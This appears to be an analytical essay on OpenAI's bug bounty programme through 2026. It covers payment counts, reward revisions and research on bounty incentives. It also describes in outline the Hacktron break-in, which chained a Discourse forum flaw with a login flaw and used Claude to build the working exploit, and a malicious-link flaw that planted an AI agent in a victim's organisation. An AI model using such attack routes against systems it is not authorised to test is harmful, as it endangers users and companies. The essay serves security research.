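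On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was preparing another security sprint, with the security company Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) notes that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part in the previous sprint, and that the company had not given a start date for the next. If OpenAI lets Cathedral into its research environment, the researchers could test the kind of system that failed in July, which is a kind bounty hunters can't reach.

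## What the payment record and research show about the higher ceiling

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any assessment of what the $100,000 maximum achieved. The evidence has to come from Bugcrowd's payment figures, a break-in that researchers disclosed in 2026, OpenAI's later changes to its rewards, and studies of other companies' programmes.

### Payments since March 2025

By late March 2026, OpenAI had rewarded 409 reports since the programme opened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. eWeek had put the total at 209 a year earlier. OpenAI rewarded about 200 reports in the first year of the higher maximum, or roughly 17 a month, up from nine a month before the increase.

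The higher maximum may have helped, but many other things changed that year. OpenAI released new products, including its Atlas browser, which gave hunters new code to test. It also doubled the rewards for IDORs for five weeks, and hunters had better AI tools. Without a similar programme that kept its old rewards, there is no good way to separate these causes. The count also doesn't show how many of the 200 reports were serious.

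Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, published a few days after the safety programme launched, reported that the Security Bug Bounty had rewarded 417 findings. The average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, less than half the average on the programme's first day in 2023, even though OpenAI had advertised rewards of up to $100,000 a year earlier.

The same average makes it very unlikely that OpenAI paid anyone $100,000 in those three months. Even if every other reward had been close to zero, OpenAI would have needed to reward at least 170 reports in the period to keep the average that low, and it had rewarded only about 200 in the whole year.

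There also seems to be no public record of a $100,000 award in any other period. OpenAI may still have paid one, since it doesn't list individual payments and it decides whether bug hunters can publish their reports.

One public report received OpenAI's top severity rating but earned far less than the maximum bounty. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes an ordinary ChatGPT session that produced what looked like a stranger's medical records. Reviewers first closed Uzonyi's report as not reproducible. OpenAI later found an underlying problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions", fixed it, rated the report P1, the top severity, and paid him $2,000, a fiftieth of the maximum. It did not confirm that the records were real or belonged to another user, so the flaw may have been less serious than Uzonyi believes.

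### The Hacktron case

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, explains that they combined two flaws. The first was in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, and gave them control of the forum's server. The second was in OpenAI's login system and let them get from the forum into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there, including OpenAI employees.

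One employee's Codex account had access to an internal OpenAI code repository. The researchers used the account to propose a harmless change to the code, to prove they had got in, and then stopped. In a post quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026), Hacktron said all of this took "less than 72 hours".

The attack was also cheap. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) puts the cost of model use at under $3,000, which includes a campaign against several other companies' software but not the researchers' time. People chose the target and found the login flaw, while Claude's main contribution was turning the forum flaw into a working attack. An older version of Claude had tried over several sessions to make the attack reliable and failed. Hacktron gave the problem to Claude Opus 5 within hours of its release, and it produced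 a working version in about three hours.

OpenAI fixed its login flaw about 14 hours after receiving the report and paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September. The Hacker News quotes OpenAI as replying that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The bounty programme did not cover testing of the forum.

OpenAI has a point about the forum, because hunters have little reason to respect a company's scope if it pays for attacks on systems outside it. But $6,500 still looks low for the login flaw alone. Without it, Hacktron would have had access only to the help forum. Trent points out that an attacker who controlled any other service using the same login could have reached the same accounts.

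The sum was also the top of the ordinary range in March 2025 and the largest reward offered when the programme launched, so OpenAI seems to have treated the flaw as serious but ordinary. The best argument for this is that an attacker had to break into another service first, which makes an attack less likely, though Hacktron had just done it in three days. Hunters could reasonably conclude that very few flaws will count as "exceptional" if a route into employees' accounts and internal code does not.

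Trent also contrasts the award with what a criminal buyer might have paid for the same access, and mentions one commentator's unsupported guess of a thousand times as much. OpenAI has to offer enough that honest researchers choose to look at its systems rather than someone else's, but it doesn't have to match a criminal buyer's price, because many researchers would never sell to criminals.

Money may not have mattered much to Hacktron, which sells security tools. National news coverage of a break-in at OpenAI was probably worth far more to it than $6,500. Other security firms have similar reasons to look for flaws in ChatGPT. The Hacker News covered findings from Tenable in November 2025, Check Point in March 2026 and Zenity Labs in July 2026. Zenity's finding was a critical flaw that let a single malicious link set up an AI agent inside a victim's organisation, with a real employee's access.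 Firms like these welcome a larger bounty, but they might well have done the work without it.

OpenAI's November 2026 partnership with Cathedral gives one outside firm more direct access. OpenAI says it wants the firm's different "expertise and approaches to finding weaknesses". Researchers with that access could examine a login system without first breaking into a forum, and OpenAI wouldn't have to argue afterwards about which part of the attack was in scope.

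### The November 2026 revision

In its post announcing the Cathedral partnership, OpenAI linked to a revision of its bounty rewards. Pogorelec reports that the midpoint of the reward range rose more than fourfold on average for findings rated medium or higher. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API, can now earn up to $30,000 before any bonus. The limit for an exceptional critical finding, also before any bonus, is still $100,000.

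Bonuses can bring the total for such a finding to $172,000. One bonus multiplies the payment for high-quality reports. OpenAI reasons that a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it, which helps engineers fix it. A five-tier loyalty programme also gives larger bonuses to hunters at higher tiers.

OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet rewarded. It also promised to pay the difference on any bounty from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under the new ranges. This is fair to people who reported a flaw just before the change, and it may make hunters slightly less likely to hold back a report in the hope of a higher bounty. Hacktron had received its money about two months earlier, so it would have missed the cut-off.

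The revision makes the March 2025 increase look lopsided. In 2023, OpenAI's maximum was about three times the top of its ordinary range. The March 2025 increase raised only the maximum, to about 15 times the top of that range. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for ordinary critical findings, so the maximum is again a little over three times as large.

OpenAI had probably concluded by the autumn of 2026 that its ordinary rewards were too low to attract the reports it wanted, since it quadrupled them. This doesn't prove that they were already too low in March 2025. Since then, AI had made attacks cheaper, OpenAI's products had gained access to more of their users' data and accounts, and the company had been through the Hugging Face incident. The coverage of Hacktron's $6,500, about six weeks before the revision, may also have contributed.

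### Studies of reward size

Research on other programmes gives some idea of what to expect from higher rewards. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed data from HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd. A company may pay more because its flaws are hard to find, so comparing programmes that pay more with those that pay less can mislead. Sridhar and Ng used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of the reward from the company's reasons for setting it.

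They estimated that the supply of valid reports had a price elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, so a company that raised its rewards by 10% could expect 1% to 2% more valid reports. They concluded that hunters care a good deal about things other than money, such as reputation and experience.

If the same elasticity held, quadrupling every reward would bring in about 15% to 32% more valid reports. This extrapolates the estimate a long way, but it suggests that even the November 2026 revision might not change the number of reports dramatically. The March 2025 increase should have had an even smaller effect, because it left most rewards unchanged.

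A company that raises its maximum bounty is mainly hoping for a few excellent findings. The number of valid reports doesn't fully show whether it got them, because a minor flaw counts the same as a disastrous one.

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the reports Google received before and after it raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% for flaws in the highest-impact tier. Google received more high-value bugs after the increase. Some came from experienced hunters who shifted to the better-paid targets, and some from skilled researchers who were new to the programme.

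The evidence from Google is the best support for OpenAI's 2025 increase. It isn't conclusive even for Google, because the company raised rewards for everyone at once, leaving no randomly chosen group of hunters on the old rewards for comparison. Google also published amounts for particular kinds of flaw and system, so hunters could see where to look. OpenAI raised a single figure and used a vague phrase to describe what would earn it. I expect a weaker response to that, though nobody seems to have measured it.

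### What the increase is worth to a hunter

Suppose, for illustration, that a bug hunter considering a two-week search of OpenAI's systems has a 1% chance of finding something that earns the maximum bounty. Raising that maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 increases the hunter's expected return by $800, from $200 to $1,000. That adds $10 for each hour of an 80-hour search.

For a hunter with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning the top bounty, the higher ceiling adds only $80 to the expected payout. That chance depends on whether the hunter finds a critical flaw and whether OpenAI then calls it exceptional.

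If the same hunter has a 10% chance of finding an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, raising the reward for it from $6,500 to $30,000 would increase the expected return by $2,350, almost three times as much as the higher maximum added. The hunter would also be ten times as likely to be paid as with a 1% chance at $100,000, which would presumably matter to someone who lives on bounties.

### Cheap searches and weak reports

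AI changes this calculation by making the search cheaper. Before the OpenAI break-in, Hacktron's chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, used Claude to build a working attack on an outdated copy of the Chrome browser. According to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*, he spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. The article puts the full cost at about $6,283, which implies that the $2,283 excludes his time and that his time is valued at $200 an hour. It also reports that a Google programme for such attacks pays $10,000.

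If AI cut the cost of the two-week search to $500, including the hunter's time, a hunter with a 1% chance of earning the maximum would lose money on average with a $20,000 maximum and make money with a $100,000 one. So a high maximum could matter more now than it did in March 2025.

Other bounty hunters have the same tools, and programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so more competition lowers each hunter's odds. OpenAI is also searching its own code with its Defense Factory's AI agents. The Hacker News reports that one of the company's security tools found 10,561 high-severity issues in other organisations' software within 30 days. If OpenAI's agents find most of the easier flaws first, outsiders will have to look for more unusual ones, and a 1% chance of a payout could fall to 0.1%.

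Cheap searches for flaws can still produce valuable reports. Abdullahi (2026) attributes changes in how people find flaws partly to AI-assisted reporting in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*. Microsoft paid its record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each.

But AI also makes it easy to write a report that looks convincing and is wrong. If sending one takes almost no effort, even a one-in-10,000 chance of $100,000 is worth taking, because its expected value is $10. The company does most of the work. At half an hour each, a thousand such reports would take 500 hours to review, and hunters with real findings would wait longer for an answer. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty into a public and a private programme in 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated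 reports*).

OpenAI's new bonuses seem well suited to this problem because they reward reliable demonstrations and a good record, which are hard to fake in bulk. The risk is that reviewers become too quick to dismiss newcomers whose findings are hard to reproduce, as nearly happened with Uzonyi's report. He argues that reviewers should check any reported leak of another user's data against internal records before closing the case, because an outsider can't tell whether a chatbot has leaked real information or made it up. That seems right to me, but checking records takes longer than trying to reproduce the leak, and reviewers will have less time for it if weak reports keep multiplying.
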